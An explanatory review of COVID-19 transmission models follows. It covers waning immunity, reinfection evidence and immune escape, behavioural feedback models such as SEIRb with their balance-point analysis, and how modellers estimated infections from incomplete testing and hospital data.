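Kissler, Tedijanto and colleagues (2020) had no long-term data on the new virus, so in *Projecting the transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 through the postpandemic period* they drew on data for two related coronaviruses, OC43 and HKU1, which cause common colds. They used laboratory tests and visits to doctors to estimate how infections with each virus rose and fell in the United States over five seasons. In the SEIRS model that fitted best, immunity lasted about 45 weeks, infection with either virus gave some protection against the other, and $R_0$ varied from 1.7 in summer to 2.2 in winter.

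They then added SARS-CoV-2 as a third virus and ran the model to 2025 with different assumptions about its immunity:

- With 40 weeks of immunity, outbreaks came every year.
- With two years, they tended to come every other year.
- With permanent immunity, the virus could disappear for five years or more after a major outbreak.
- With two years of immunity and mild cross-protection from the cold viruses, it seemed to vanish for up to three years and then returned in 2024.

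In the model, distancing could also postpone infections and leave more people susceptible to a later wave. In a run with 20 weeks of measures that cut transmission by 60%, so few people became immune that the later wave was nearly as large as one with no measures. Kissler and colleagues concluded that countries might need distancing on and off into 2022 without a vaccine or better treatment.

Saad-Roy, Wagner and colleagues (2020), in *Immune life history, vaccination, and the dynamics of SARS-CoV-2*, allowed for partial immunity. When full immunity ended, people moved into a separate stock where their risk of infection was $\varepsilon$ times the original risk. Immunity is lifelong if $\varepsilon$ is 0, as with measles, and people become fully susceptible again if it is 1.

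In their pessimistic scenario, full immunity lasted six months, $\varepsilon$ was 0.7, and 21% of reinfections were severe, compared with 14% of first infections. In the optimistic scenario, full immunity lasted two years, $\varepsilon$ was 0.5, and 7% of reinfections were severe. The first wave was the same in both, so even perfect data from that wave could not have shown which scenario would follow.

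Saad-Roy and colleagues modelled two futures over five years, with a vaccine introduced after 18 months and given to 1% of susceptible people a week. In the optimistic future, where vaccine immunity lasted a year, vaccination suppressed further outbreaks for the rest of the period. In the pessimistic future, where vaccine immunity lasted three months, vaccination made the later peaks smaller but didn't prevent them.

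The optimistic result relied on a low reproduction number, averaging about 1.75, which the modellers took from HKU1. Multiplying it by an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 gives 0.875, which is below the 1 needed for reinfections alone to keep the virus circulating. With an $R_0$ of 5, the same partial immunity gives 2.5, well above that threshold. Saad-Roy and colleagues knew that early estimates for SARS-CoV-2 were higher, but thought the HKU1 values might suit the longer term better.

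Boosters can restore lost immunity without infection. *COVID-19 endgame* (Are, Song and colleagues, 2022), a Canadian study separate from Rahmandad and Sterman's, added a stock of vaccinated people to the SEIRS model and applied it to British Columbia and South Africa. With a reproduction number of 5, one year of immunity, a vaccine that was 80% effective and a few imported infections, the model's steady state had more than 100 new infections per 100,000 people per day.

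With the same reproduction number and duration of immunity, the simple formula gives about 213 infections per 100,000 people a day. The model's figure is lower because it includes boosters. In the model, 0.7% of susceptible people are vaccinated each day, and the vaccination works in 80% of cases. When a fifth of the population is susceptible, boosters restore immunity to about 112 people per 100,000 each day. This replaces about half of the lost immunity, and infections replace the rest. The assumed vaccination rate is generous, because it means people get a booster about five months after losing their immunity, on average, and keep doing so indefinitely.

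### How dangerous reinfections are

Lavine and colleagues expected COVID-19 to become mild even if the virus did not change. They started from a survey of antibodies to the four coronaviruses that cause colds. Children first caught these viruses at an average age between 3.4 and 5.1 years, and almost everyone had been infected by 15. Nobody older than 15 had detectable IgM, an antibody typical of a first infection, which suggested that adults were relying on immune memory from earlier infections.

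On this view, COVID-19 was so deadly in 2020 because older adults were catching the virus for the first time. In the model's steady state, first infections occur almost entirely in babies and young children, who rarely die of it. Older people catch the virus repeatedly but keep the protection against severe disease that they gained in childhood. The overall IFR eventually falls below 0.1%, the value Lavine and colleagues used for seasonal influenza.

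In the model, this transition takes anywhere from a few years to a few decades. It is faster when protection against infection is short, because the virus then reaches people who have not yet been infected sooner. The prediction would fail for a virus like the one that causes MERS, which is dangerous to children as well as to the old. First infections would still move into childhood, but they would remain deadly.

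In their main calculation, Lavine and colleagues assumed that hardly anyone dies of a reinfection. They relaxed this assumption in further runs and found the same broad pattern, but in January 2021 they had little direct evidence about SARS-CoV-2. They did not know whether a first infection or a vaccination at age 70 would protect as well as an infection at age four.

Stoddard, Novokhodko and colleagues (2022), in *Endemicity Is Not a Victory*, made nearly the opposite assumption. In their model, vaccination gave protection against death that never waned, but a past infection gave none on reinfection. They used separate SEIRS stocks for vaccinated and unvaccinated Americans, with a population of 330 million, ten days of infectiousness and vaccination rates of 90% above the age of 65 and 70% below it. They varied $R_0$ from 2 to 9, the duration of immunity after infection from 3 to 24 months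 and the IFR in unvaccinated people from 0.05% to 5%.

The modellers' best estimates were an $R_0$ of 5, immunity lasting 18 months, and an IFR of about 0.7%, the same as the original strain's. With a vaccine that halved the risk of infection and prevented 90% of deaths among those infected, the model gave about 250,000 American deaths a year. If the vaccine prevented only 70% of those deaths, the figure rose to 400,000. By comparison, influenza kills 12,000 to 52,000 Americans a year.

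Stoddard and colleagues also disputed the common belief that viruses evolve to become milder. They calculated that almost 99% of transmission happens before the average time of death, so even a strain that killed everyone it infected would lose only 1.3% of its ability to spread. This is a good reason not to count on a milder virus, but it does not refute Lavine and colleagues, whose prediction depends on people's immunity, not on a change in the virus.

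The two papers disagree about the IFR of reinfections. Stoddard and colleagues acknowledged that lasting protection against death would require a lower IFR in their model, and they presented their figures as an exploration of risks rather than a specific prediction. But the figure of 250,000 deaths comes from applying an IFR from a population not previously exposed to the virus to one in which almost every infection would be a reinfection.

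### What later data showed

The best test of these assumptions comes from Qatar. In *Differential protection against SARS-CoV-2 reinfection pre- and post-Omicron* (2025), Chemaitelly, Ayoub and colleagues compared people who tested positive with similar people who tested negative in the same week. If past infection protects, it should be less common among those who test positive. They estimated how well one infection protected against another when both occurred before Omicron, and when both were Omicron infections.

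| Time since previous infection | Protection against reinfection before Omicron | Protection against reinfection in the Omicron era |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | 78% | 81% |
| 6 to 9 months | 86% | 60% |
| 9 to 12 months | 80% | 28% |
| More than a year | 80% | 5% |

Kissler and colleagues' 40 weeks of immunity would have looked far too short in 2021, but about right after Omicron. Other Omicron-era estimates show slower waning. *Early COVID-19 and protection from Omicron in a highly vaccinated population*, a Canadian study, cites meta-analyses that put protection at about 40% a year after infection, and *Characteristics of SARS-CoV-2 Reinfection and Ancestral RBD-Blocking Antibody Levels*, from Shanghai, cites a figure of 45.3% without giving a time since infection. The differences matter for the death toll, but all these estimates rule out the permanent immunity that would have let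 the virus disappear. By the winter of 2024–25, 95.5% of English blood donors had antibodies that only an infection produces, according to *Perspective Overview of Changing Population Immunity to COVID-19*, and the virus was still spreading.

Protection against severe disease lasted much longer, as Lavine and colleagues had assumed. In Qatar it was 98% before Omicron, with no sign of waning. None of the 230 severe Omicron cases in the analysis was in a person with a previous recorded Omicron infection, but with so few cases, the estimate of protection more than a year after infection is too uncertain to be very useful. Qatar's population is also unusually young.

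*Sustained natural immunity following SARS-CoV-2 infection against severe COVID-19 outcomes* (Haider, Cerqueira-Silva and colleagues, 2025) analysed a larger set of tests, from Brazil and Scotland up to April 2022. Unvaccinated Brazilians who had recovered from infection less than six months earlier had 0.10 times the odds of hospitalisation or death of people with no immunity. The ratio was still 0.12 after a year, and it was 0.15 during the Omicron period. For symptomatic reinfection, the ratio rose from 0.19 within six months to 0.42 after a year. In Scotland it fell from 0.09 to 0.04, which would mean that protection grew with time since infection. More likely, something about who got tested distorted the Scottish figure.

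The Brazilian ratios also allow a rough check on Saad-Roy and colleagues. Dividing 0.12 by 0.42 suggests that a symptomatic reinfection after a year was about 30% as likely to be severe as a first infection, lower than the 50% they assumed even in their optimistic future. However, immunity to infection in the Omicron era lasted less than the two years required for that future.

However, COVID-19 has not yet become as mild as a common cold. *Early COVID-19 and protection from Omicron in a highly vaccinated population* notes that severe illness from COVID-19 still exceeded that from influenza in 2023 and early 2024. This does not refute the prediction by Lavine and colleagues, which allowed decades for the transition, but such a long time frame also makes the prediction hard to refute.

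Stoddard and colleagues' best estimate of 250,000 deaths a year now looks much too high. *Interim Estimated Effectiveness of 2025-2026 COVID-19 Vaccines in Adults* cites a CDC estimate of 99,000 to 180,000 American hospitalisations for COVID-19 from October 2025 to February 2026. At 250,000 deaths a year, about 104,000 people would have died in those five months, more than the lower estimate of hospitalisations. Even the 128,000 deaths a year in the worked example would mean about 53,000 over the period, or roughly one death for every two to three hospitalisations. That ratio is implausibly high, so the IFR, the infection rate or both must by then have been well below the values used in the example.

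### Why immune escape breaks a fixed waning rate

People become susceptible again when their immune response weakens, or when the virus changes so that the response no longer recognises it well, which is called immune escape. The SEIRS model combines both in the single rate $\omega$. This works tolerably if the virus changes gradually, but it fails when a very different variant arrives, because millions of people lose protection in the same few weeks, however recently they gained it.

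In the earlier worked example, with an $R_0$ of 5 and one year of immunity, the steady state has 20% of people susceptible, 78% immune and an $R$ of 1. Suppose a new variant then evades immunity in half of the immune people. The susceptible share jumps to 59%, an increase that would have taken about eight months of waning with no new infections, and $R$ jumps to almost 3. A large wave follows, although neither $R_0$ nor anyone's immune memory has changed.

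Are and colleagues compared these changes by halving the vaccine's effectiveness either gradually (drift) or within days (shift). The sudden loss produced a steep wave before infections settled down. After Omicron emerged, they revised the model so that the variant could infect vaccinated and recovered people directly. With a reproduction number of 5 and a year of immunity, the share of people infected at any one time in the steady state rose from about 0.5% to 1.25%. A new variant can thus change the long-run level of infection as well as cause a wave.

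A fixed rate can be badly misleading, as the pre-Omicron data from Qatar show. Protection barely fell between the first year and the second, so a modeller who fitted $\omega$ to those data might reasonably have chosen ten years of immunity. That estimate would have been wrong, and more data from the same period would have made the modeller more confident in it. With ten years of immunity, the formula gives 0.08 infections per person per year, about a tenth of the rate with one year.

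Other studies suggest that the virus was a major cause of the change. *The cumulative incidence and infection hospitalisation risk of SARS-CoV-2 by variant* reports that reinfections in England became more common during the pandemic, but reinfection with the same variant remained relatively rare. In *Demographic and socioeconomic characteristics associated with SARS-CoV-2 reinfection*, reinfections made up 1.0% of cases in the Gamma wave, 2.3% in Delta and 7.9% in Omicron. Part of that rise would have happened anyway, because each wave left more people who could be reinfected.

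A constant rate of waning does not fit well even within the Omicron era, because it implies that protection falls by the same proportion in each equal period. In Qatar, protection fell from 81% to 60% in three months. At a constant rate, it would have fallen to about 44% after another three months, but it fell to 28%. Some modellers had already used a more flexible pattern. *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 with waning immunity in the UK population* drew the duration of immunity from a gamma distribution, which can make most people lose protection at around the same time after infection, and gave people with severe illness a different duration from others. This can describe a steeper decline, but it still ties the loss of immunity to the date of a person's last infection rather than to the arrival of a variant.

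Modellers could include an escape variant only by assuming its date and size. Public Health Ontario's *COVID-19 What Does Endemic Mean*, published in December 2021 as Omicron was spreading around the world, stated that it was unknown "if and when" a variant with significant immune escape would emerge. Are and colleagues could include Omicron because they revised their model after it arrived. They still doubted that the largest waves in their projections would occur, since governments would probably bring back restrictions before cases rose that far.

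## Modelling how people and governments respond to risk

A modeller who expects governments to step in before a wave peaks can state this as a caveat, as Are and colleagues did, or include it in the equation for $\beta$. This choice can greatly change the results. If a variant raises $R$ from 1 to almost 3, the model produces one huge wave when nobody changes their behaviour, but when people avoid each other as deaths rise, the wave stops earlier and leaves more people susceptible to the next one.

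### Ways to put behaviour into a model

The simplest approach is to assume that behaviour stays fixed, which leaves few unknowns to estimate. This assumption is reasonable in the first weeks of an outbreak, before anyone has reacted, or for a forecast of a week or two in a calm period. Modellers can also use it to estimate how bad an epidemic would be if nobody did anything. It works poorly for a year in which schools closed, reopened and closed again.

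Many modellers use outside data to represent behaviour. *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) includes one such model, based on Google's reports of how often people visited shops, workplaces and other places. If visits are $m$ per cent below normal, the model multiplies transmission by $(1-m/100)^2$, because a contact requires two people to be out. A 40% fall in visits therefore cuts transmission by 64%. The method uses data on what people did, so it needs no theory of why they did it. But forecasts require future visit levels, and Gozzi and colleagues had to assume that visits would stay at their latest level.

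Other modellers lower $\beta$ on the date of a lockdown, or scale it by an index of how strict the rules are. Policy dates are public and exact, and they make policies easy to compare. However, Bagaforo, Dupas and colleagues (2026) note in *A scoping review of COVID-19 modelling studies in Belgium 2020-2024* that such an index does not measure whether people follow the rules.

In a model with an on-off threshold, the model's own projections determine when restrictions begin. Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, describe an example from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington. In the scenario the institute considered most likely, restrictions switched on or off when projected deaths in a place crossed 8 per million per day, or 80 a day in a state of ten million people. Thresholds are realistic in that governments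 change rules on particular days, and officials can read a threshold as a plan. But people in such a model behave the same at one daily death per million as at seven, whereas real people often stay at home before anyone orders them to.

Rational-choice models assume that people weigh the benefits of going out against the risk of infection, or that a central planner picks the policy that does the most good. Because these models derive behaviour from what people want, they can also predict how people will react to something new, such as a vaccine or more generous sick pay. But the modeller has to put a value on both a dinner with friends and a small chance of dying, and has to assume that people judge the risk well enough to act on those values.

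Fear can also spread from person to person, much as the virus does. *Simulating nationwide coupled disease and fear spread in an agent-based model* (Kitson, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) simulated about 322 million individual Americans who could catch fear from people they met or from local media. Frightened people took precautions or stayed at home. Repeated waves were common when the media spread fear and people reacted strongly to it, but rare when fear passed only through personal contact. A model like this can represent differences in fear between neighbouring towns, but it needs many assumptions about fear that could hardly be tested with death counts alone.

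In a model with a continuous response, transmission falls gradually as perceived risk rises. The modeller does not need to forecast mobility or list future policies, because the model calculates behaviour from the deaths it simulates. It treats mask mandates, cancelled parties and closed schools as parts of one response, which keeps the number of parameters small but makes it impossible to tell which measure worked.

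### The SEIRb response step by step

SEIRb (the "b" stands for behaviour) is Rahmandad and colleagues' version of the SEIR model with a continuous response. It keeps the usual four stocks but leaves out waning immunity, vaccination and variants, so it suits the first year of the pandemic better than later ones. For each US state, the modellers estimated the normal transmission rate, the IFR and four numbers that describe the response.

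The calculation starts with deaths. Let $d$ be the number of deaths per million people per day. People and governments do not react to $d$ immediately. They react to perceived risk, $f$, which moves towards $d$ with a delay of $\tau$ days:

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{d-f}{\tau}, \qquad \tau = \begin{cases}\tau_{\text{up}} & \text{if } d > f,\\ \tau_{\text{down}} & \text{if } d < f.\end{cases}$$

If deaths jump to a new level and stay there, perceived risk moves about 63% of the way to its new level in $\tau$ days. With two delays, the model can represent people adopting precautions faster than they abandon them.

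Perceived risk then determines transmission:

$$\beta = \beta_0 \cdot \frac{w}{(1+\alpha f)^{\gamma}}.$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the transmission rate under normal behaviour, and $w$ is the effect of the weather, which is 1 in average conditions and higher when the weather favours the virus. Responsiveness, $\alpha$, determines how strongly transmission falls for a given perceived risk, and $\gamma$ changes the steepness of the curve. (This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the recovery rate in the SEIR equations.)

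When $f$ is zero, behaviour is normal. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, a perceived risk of one death per million per day halves transmission, two deaths cut it to a third, and nine cut it to a tenth. Each additional death has less effect than the one before, which is plausible because people probably start by giving up the contacts they value least. With $\gamma = 2$, the same three levels of risk cut transmission to a quarter, a ninth and a hundredth.

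The new value of $\beta$ goes into the ordinary SEIR equations and determines how many people catch the virus. Some of them die, and their deaths change $f$, which makes behaviour endogenous to the model.

### Why R keeps returning to 1

With $s = S/N$ for the susceptible share, the effective reproduction number is

$$R = \frac{R_0\, w\, s}{(1+\alpha f)^{\gamma}}.$$

The balancing loop between deaths and behaviour pulls $R$ towards 1. When $R$ is above 1, deaths rise until precautions bring $R$ down, and if it falls below 1, deaths decline until people relax and $R$ rises again.

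Delays usually make the response to risk overshoot. While infections are growing, people are still reacting to the smaller number of deaths several weeks earlier, so they do too little. After the peak, they stay careful for some time even though infections are already falling. Deaths can therefore come in waves even without a change in the weather or a new variant.

Rahmandad and colleagues use this to explain why the constant model forecasts better than one might expect. When $R$ is near 1, the number of infections changes slowly, so next month's deaths will probably resemble this month's.

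The level at which deaths settle follows from setting $R = 1$. In average weather,

$$(1+\alpha f)^{\gamma} = R_0\, s, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f = \frac{(R_0\, s)^{1/\gamma} - 1}{\alpha}.$$

Deaths are steady at this balance point, so perceived risk equals the actual death rate. If $R_0 = 3$, $s = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, then $f = 2/\alpha$. The table also uses an illustrative IFR of 0.5%.

| Responsiveness $\alpha$ | Deaths per million per day | Cut in transmission | Infections per million per day | Time to infect a tenth of the population |
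|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | two thirds | 4,000 | 25 days |
| 1 | 2 | two thirds | 400 | 250 days |
| 10 | 0.2 | two thirds | 40 | about 7 years |

Transmission falls by two thirds in every row, because that is the reduction needed to bring $R$ from 3 to 1. In a country of ten million people, 200 people die each day in the least responsive case and two in the most responsive, although both populations reduce their contact by about the same amount.

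The last column shows how long each balance could last. The formula treats $s$ as constant, but with $\alpha = 0.1$ the susceptible share falls noticeably within weeks. Immunity then provides part of the reduction in transmission that previously came from precautions. Once half the population is immune, $R_0 s$ is 1.5 and the balance is at 5 deaths per million per day instead of 20. With $\alpha = 10$, a country can stay near its original balance for years while it waits for a vaccine.

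Contagiousness matters much more in this model than in the SEIRS steady state, where doubling $R_0$ hardly changed the infection rate. With $\alpha = 1$, doubling $R_0$ from 3 to 6 raises the equilibrium death rate from 2 per million per day to 5. If $R_0$ is 3, a winter that increases transmission by 20% raises the death rate from 2 to 2.6.

The IFR, by contrast, does not appear in the formula. Suppose better treatment halves it from 0.5% to 0.25% while $s$ stays the same. With $\alpha = 1$, the balance is still 2 deaths per million per day, but it now takes 800 infections per million per day to cause them instead of 400. Deaths fall at first, so people relax and infections rise until deaths return to their old level and people resume their old precautions. The treatment still saves lives during the transition, and it also helps later because doubling infections builds immunity twice as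 fast. But if people behave this way, halving the IFR will not halve deaths permanently.

### Estimates from 92 countries

A more detailed model from Rahmandad's group covered 92 countries up to 22 December 2020 and also represented testing and hospital capacity. On average, countries responded to rising risk with a delay of 38 days and relaxed with a delay of 245 days. If deaths jumped from zero to 10 per million per day, perceived risk would reach 6.3 after 38 days. If deaths then dropped to zero, perceived risk would still be 5.4 after another 38 days.

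Both delays varied widely between countries, with standard deviations of 53 and 188 days. The average delay in relaxing is also less certain, because less than ten months had passed since WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, and few countries could have shown a complete return to normal behaviour in that time.

The model included adherence fatigue, meaning that the more people had cut their contacts over the previous 100 days, the less they responded to a given perceived risk. In a simulation without fatigue, the 92 countries had 47% fewer infections and 45% fewer deaths by late December. The effect was this large because, in the balance-point formula, halving the responsiveness $\alpha$ doubles the deaths needed to keep $R$ at 1. However, the model did not include new variants, so its estimate of fatigue may partly reflect the effect of a more contagious virus.

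Countries differed much more in their death rates than in their estimated $R$. Over the six months to 22 December, the estimated $R$ averaged 1.19 across countries, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Daily deaths per million ranged from 0.033 at the 10th percentile to 3.7 at the 90th, more than a hundredfold difference. In the simple formula with $R_0 = 3$, these death rates correspond to $\alpha$ values of about 61 and 0.54.

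An average $R$ of 1.19 is only loosely close to 1, since ten rounds of transmission at that value multiply infections almost sixfold. Many countries were heading into a severe winter. The estimates support the claim that $R$ stays within a narrow band much more strongly than the claim that countries had reached a steady balance.

The modellers concluded that a country could save many lives at little extra economic cost by responding more strongly to the same risk. This follows from the equal cuts in transmission in the table. However, a country that has already settled at a high death rate must first cut contacts further to reach a lower one. Equal cuts in contact can also differ greatly in economic cost, for example if one comes from masks and the other from closing schools.

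The group also projected deaths to the end of June 2021. Vaccinating about half the population by then, with a perfect vaccine and people at high risk first, reduced cumulative deaths by 9%. Making countries 20% more responsive reduced them by 12%. Vaccination had such a small effect because people in the model became less cautious as deaths fell, as they did after treatment improved. This result depends on the questionable assumption that vaccination changes behaviour only by reducing deaths.

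### Did people relax after vaccination?

Survey evidence is mixed on whether COVID-19 vaccines made people less cautious. Across 16 European countries, vaccinated people had 1.31 times as many social contacts as unvaccinated people, while large repeated surveys in France found little sign of systematic relaxation. In *Estimating behavioural relaxation induced by COVID-19 vaccines*, Li, Gozzi and Perra (2025) cite these surveys and look for the effect in weekly deaths from British Columbia, Lombardy, London and São Paulo during the first months of vaccination.

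The baseline model used mobility and policy data to represent behaviour. Four other models added a group of people who dropped their precautions and therefore had a higher risk of infection. In two of them, any susceptible person could join this group, and in the other two only vaccinated people could. People moved in and out of the group either at constant rates or at rates that depended on vaccine coverage and recent deaths.

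The best of these models reduced the error in fitted deaths by 9.8% in Lombardy, 6.1% in São Paulo and 2.0% in London. In British Columbia, all four models did worse than the baseline. Extra parameters almost always improve a fit somewhat, so Li and colleagues also used two measures that penalise complexity. The baseline scored better in three regions on one measure and in all four regions on the stricter one. In most of the fits, fewer than 20% of people had relaxed at any given time.

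This is weak evidence against the 92-country projection. If vaccinated people went out more, Google's mobility data would have recorded at least some of the change, and the baseline model would already have included it, a possibility Li and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison therefore tests for relaxation beyond what the mobility and policy data showed. Li and colleagues also describe the wider problem of non-identifiability, in which different combinations of parameters fit the same deaths about equally well. In one model of São Paulo, relaxation changed deaths by about 30%, but the middle half of the simulations ranged from 8% to 68%.

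### What goes wrong without a response

The case for including some response is stronger. In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) fitted four models to deaths from March to July 2020 in 19 American states and the District of Columbia. One model kept transmission constant. In the other three, transmission fell as deaths rose, with a different formula in each. One of these was the SEIRb formula with $\gamma = 1$ and no delay.

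Each model with a response fitted better than the constant model in at least 18 of the 20 places. The model whose response combined two of the formulas, for example, fitted worse only in Iowa and New York. Deaths in most places rose steeply and declined slowly, but the constant model produced a decline that was too fast.

The constant model also gave a lower $R_0$ in all 20 places, by a median of 1.26. It uses a single transmission rate for both the steep rise in March and the slow decline in May, so the fitted rate falls between the rates that would suit each period. A model with a response can start with a high rate and lower it later. Pant and colleagues checked this explanation on artificial data with a known $R_0$. The constant model underestimated it, and the error grew with the strength of the response.

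Despite its lower $R_0$, the constant model predicted that more people would eventually be infected, by a median of 2.96 percentage points. Pant and colleagues also proved a related theorem. The SEIR equation for susceptible people gives

$$\ln\frac{S_\infty}{S_0} = -\frac{1}{N}\int_0^\infty \beta(t)\,I(t)\,dt,$$

where $S_0$ and $S_\infty$ are the numbers of susceptible people at the start and at the end. Precautions lower $\beta$ for part of the epidemic, so the same number of days of infectiousness causes fewer new infections. For any given $R_0$, it follows that an epidemic with a response infects no more people than one without.

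The theorem does not fully explain the result from the 20 places, because the two kinds of model had different values of $R_0$ there. Their estimates of the risk of death could also differ, which allowed the constant model to match the same deaths with more infections.

The infection totals are also unrealistic for 2020. In all these models, behaviour returns to normal as soon as deaths fall, so the epidemic dies out only after infections pass the immunity threshold, which is two thirds of the population at an $R_0$ of 3. According to the 92-country estimates, almost every country was still far below that threshold at the end of 2020. The comparison therefore shows the direction of the error but gives little information about how many Americans caught the virus.

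New York is an exception. Its people changed their behaviour drastically and its government imposed strict measures, yet deaths rose and fell almost symmetrically, as the constant model predicts. A modeller who sees only the death curve can apparently mistake a very fast response for no response.

### Which kind of response predicts best

Even if behaviour affects the course of an epidemic, a feedback loop may not be the best way to model it. Gozzi and colleagues compared their mobility model with two feedback models for the first wave in nine places: Bogotá, Chicago, Jakarta, London, Madrid, New York, Rio de Janeiro, Santiago de Chile and the South African province of Gauteng.

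In one feedback model, susceptible people join a cautious group as reported deaths rise and leave it at a separate rate. In the other, reported deaths reduce transmission directly. Each model repeatedly forecast deaths over the next four weeks. The table shows each model's median weighted interval score relative to a benchmark much like the constant model. A value below 1 means the model's forecasts were better than the benchmark's.

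| Model | Relative score | Forecasts that beat the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious group | 0.64 | nearly 70% |
| Mobility data | 0.67 | 60% |
| Direct response to deaths | 0.83 | 58% |

The cautious-group model performed slightly better overall, but the mobility model had the better median score in six of the nine places. In Bogotá and Gauteng, people stayed at home early in 2020 because of the worldwide alarm, so the mobility model placed the epidemic's turning point in March or April, although infections continued to rise. In the feedback models, a new variant or a reporting error can look like a change in behaviour.

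These results only partly support SEIRb, which was not in the comparison. The model with a direct response is mathematically the closest to SEIRb, and it performed worst. But it has no delay, and people in it respond to cumulative deaths, which never fall, so they never return completely to normal. The cautious-group model has separate parameters for adopting and dropping precautions, somewhat like SEIRb's two delays. Gozzi and colleagues attribute its better performance to this kind of flexibility. Removing the behavioural response from SEIRb damaged its forecasts more than removing any other feature.

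The models also gave different estimates of $R_0$. For Santiago, the mobility model estimated 4.20 and the two feedback models estimated 1.87 and 1.77, although all three used the same death data. Modellers should therefore check how each model represents behaviour before using an $R_0$ from one in another. Combining the three models usually gave better forecasts than any one of them, which suggests that each captured something the others missed.

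Such comparisons are still rare because few modellers used feedback during the pandemic. Bagaforo and colleagues found 105 models of COVID-19 in Belgium, of which 48 included behaviour. Of these, 32 used contact surveys, mobility data or both, and most of the others changed transmission on the dates of new policies. None used a feedback loop or rational choice. Whether a model included behaviour often depended on its purpose: 33 of the 39 models that assessed NPIs did, but short-term forecasts did so much less often. Bagaforo and colleagues conclude that endogenous models may perform better but that there is no consensus yet. This seems right, especially as the studies by Pant, Gozzi and their colleagues cover only the first wave, when people had no vaccine and little time to develop pandemic fatigue.

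### Whether a fitted response lasts

In the SEIRb equation, a value of $\alpha$ fitted to 2020 describes how people behaved that year. It may not hold after an election, a change in social norms or a second winter of restrictions. A model can therefore reproduce past waves very well and still fail to predict the next one.

The way people responded to risk changed, sometimes within months. In *Multivariable Behavioral Change Modeling of Epidemics in the Presence of Undetected Infections*, Ward, Deardon and Schmidt (2026) modelled people as responding to a mixture of reported cases and deaths, and estimated the weight of each. In Miami's first wave, which began in March 2020, cases had 88% of the weight. In the second, which began in June, deaths had nearly all of it. Cases rose quickly that summer and began to fall only after deaths had started to climb in mid-July. A modeller who relied on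 the spring response would have expected people to react earlier than they did.

Part of this change may have come from testing. Ward and colleagues assumed that tests found about 12% of Florida's infections in the first wave and 34% in the second, so the same number of reported cases meant a smaller outbreak in summer. In Montréal, the estimated weight on cases fell from 94% in the first wave to 46% in the second, but the second estimate is so uncertain that the true weight could be almost any percentage.

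People's response to risk is especially hard to estimate from early data. The simulation experiments in *Data-informed parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models* gave biased estimates of the response in the early stages of a pandemic. The 92-country group tested its model on data up to the end of September 2020. Most countries had not had a second wave or much fatigue by then, so the data contained little information about how strong fatigue would be.

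The alternatives also rely on assumptions about the future. A mobility model needs assumptions about future mobility, and a policy model needs a list of future policies. Assuming that behaviour stays fixed is usually worse. A rational-choice model could in principle predict how people will respond to new circumstances, but only if the modeller knows what they value and those values stay the same.

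Using several kinds of data can help modellers see when a response to risk is changing. *A Simultaneous Simulation of Human Behavior Dynamics and Epidemic Spread* combined data on death rates, mobility, fatigue and policy from eight countries. If deaths rise and mobility no longer falls, modellers can see that people have become less responsive, which is harder to tell from deaths alone.

Modellers can also run the same projection with several values of $\alpha$. If a society becomes willing to tolerate twice as many deaths before it takes the same precautions, $\alpha$ halves and deaths at the balance point double. The feedback loop still works, so assuming that it exists is safer than relying on any particular estimate of its strength.

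The effect of a wrong $\alpha$ also depends on immunity. When $R_0 s$ has fallen to 1, the balance-point formula gives $f = 0$, because immunity keeps $R$ at 1 without any precautions. A variant that escapes immunity raises $s$ and makes behaviour important again. Omicron did this at the end of 2021, when many people had been vaccinated and had lived with restrictions for almost two years, so their response in 2020 was a doubtful guide to their later behaviour.

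## Estimating the model from incomplete data

To estimate how strongly people responded to risk, a modeller needs to know how many caught the virus and how many died. In 2020 nobody knew either number for most countries. Governments counted positive tests, so a country that doubled its testing would report more cases even if infections stayed the same. Many people also died of COVID-19 without being tested.

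Hazhir Rahmandad, Tse Yang Lim and John Sterman dealt with this by simulating how cases and deaths were counted as well as how the virus spread. Their 92-country model (2021), the source of the previous section's estimates of delays and adherence fatigue, calculates how many people catch the virus, how many get a test or a hospital bed, and how many cases and deaths officials report. They adjusted the unknown parameters until the simulated reports resembled the real ones, then used the simulated infections as their estimate of actual infections.

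### Who gets a test and who gets a bed

People who catch the virus spend an average of five days in a pre-symptomatic stock and five more in a stock for infections not yet detected by testing. They then move to one of four stocks, depending on whether they have tested positive and whether they are in hospital. They recover or die after an average of 10 more days at home or 20 in hospital.

Tests and beds went mainly to people who were clearly ill. Separate stocks for each degree of illness would have made the calculations far too slow, so the modellers used a shortcut, which *Supplementary Materials for Behavioral dynamics of COVID-19* sets out. Each person has a number of severity points, $k$, which follows a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts. Each point has the same probability $p$ of failing to lead to a test, so someone with $k$ points gets a test with probability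 $1-p^k$. In a group with an average of $a$ points, the share who get a test is

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-a}a^k}{k!}\,p^k = 1-e^{-a(1-p)}.$$

The modellers assumed that the average is 1 for people with other illnesses and estimated that it is about 6 for people with COVID-19. They also assumed that infected people without symptoms, about half of those infected, never get tested. On each simulated day, the model finds the value of $p$ at which the number of people tested equals the number of tests available.

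Suppose 200 people are infected, 100 of them with symptoms, and 900 uninfected people with coughs and fevers also want a test. The test detects 70% of infections in the people who take it.

| | Few tests | More tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests available | 70 | 233 |
| Value of $p$ | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Infected people who get a test | 26 | 70 |
| Uninfected people who get a test | 44 | 163 |
| Reported cases | 18 | 49 |
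| Infections per reported case | 11 | 4 |

The outbreak is the same size in both columns. Although the sickest people have priority, most tests go to uninfected people because they far outnumber the infected. Infected people who get tested are sicker on average than those who don't, so the model gives the two groups different risks of death.

The model allocates hospital beds by a similar rule. If hospitals can admit a share $m$ of the COVID-19 patients who need a bed, they admit a smaller share, $m^2$, of the other patients who need one. Suppose other patients need all the beds, as they did before the pandemic, and COVID-19 patients need half that number in addition. Then $m^2+0.5m=1$, and hospitals admit 78% of the COVID-19 patients and 61% of the others.

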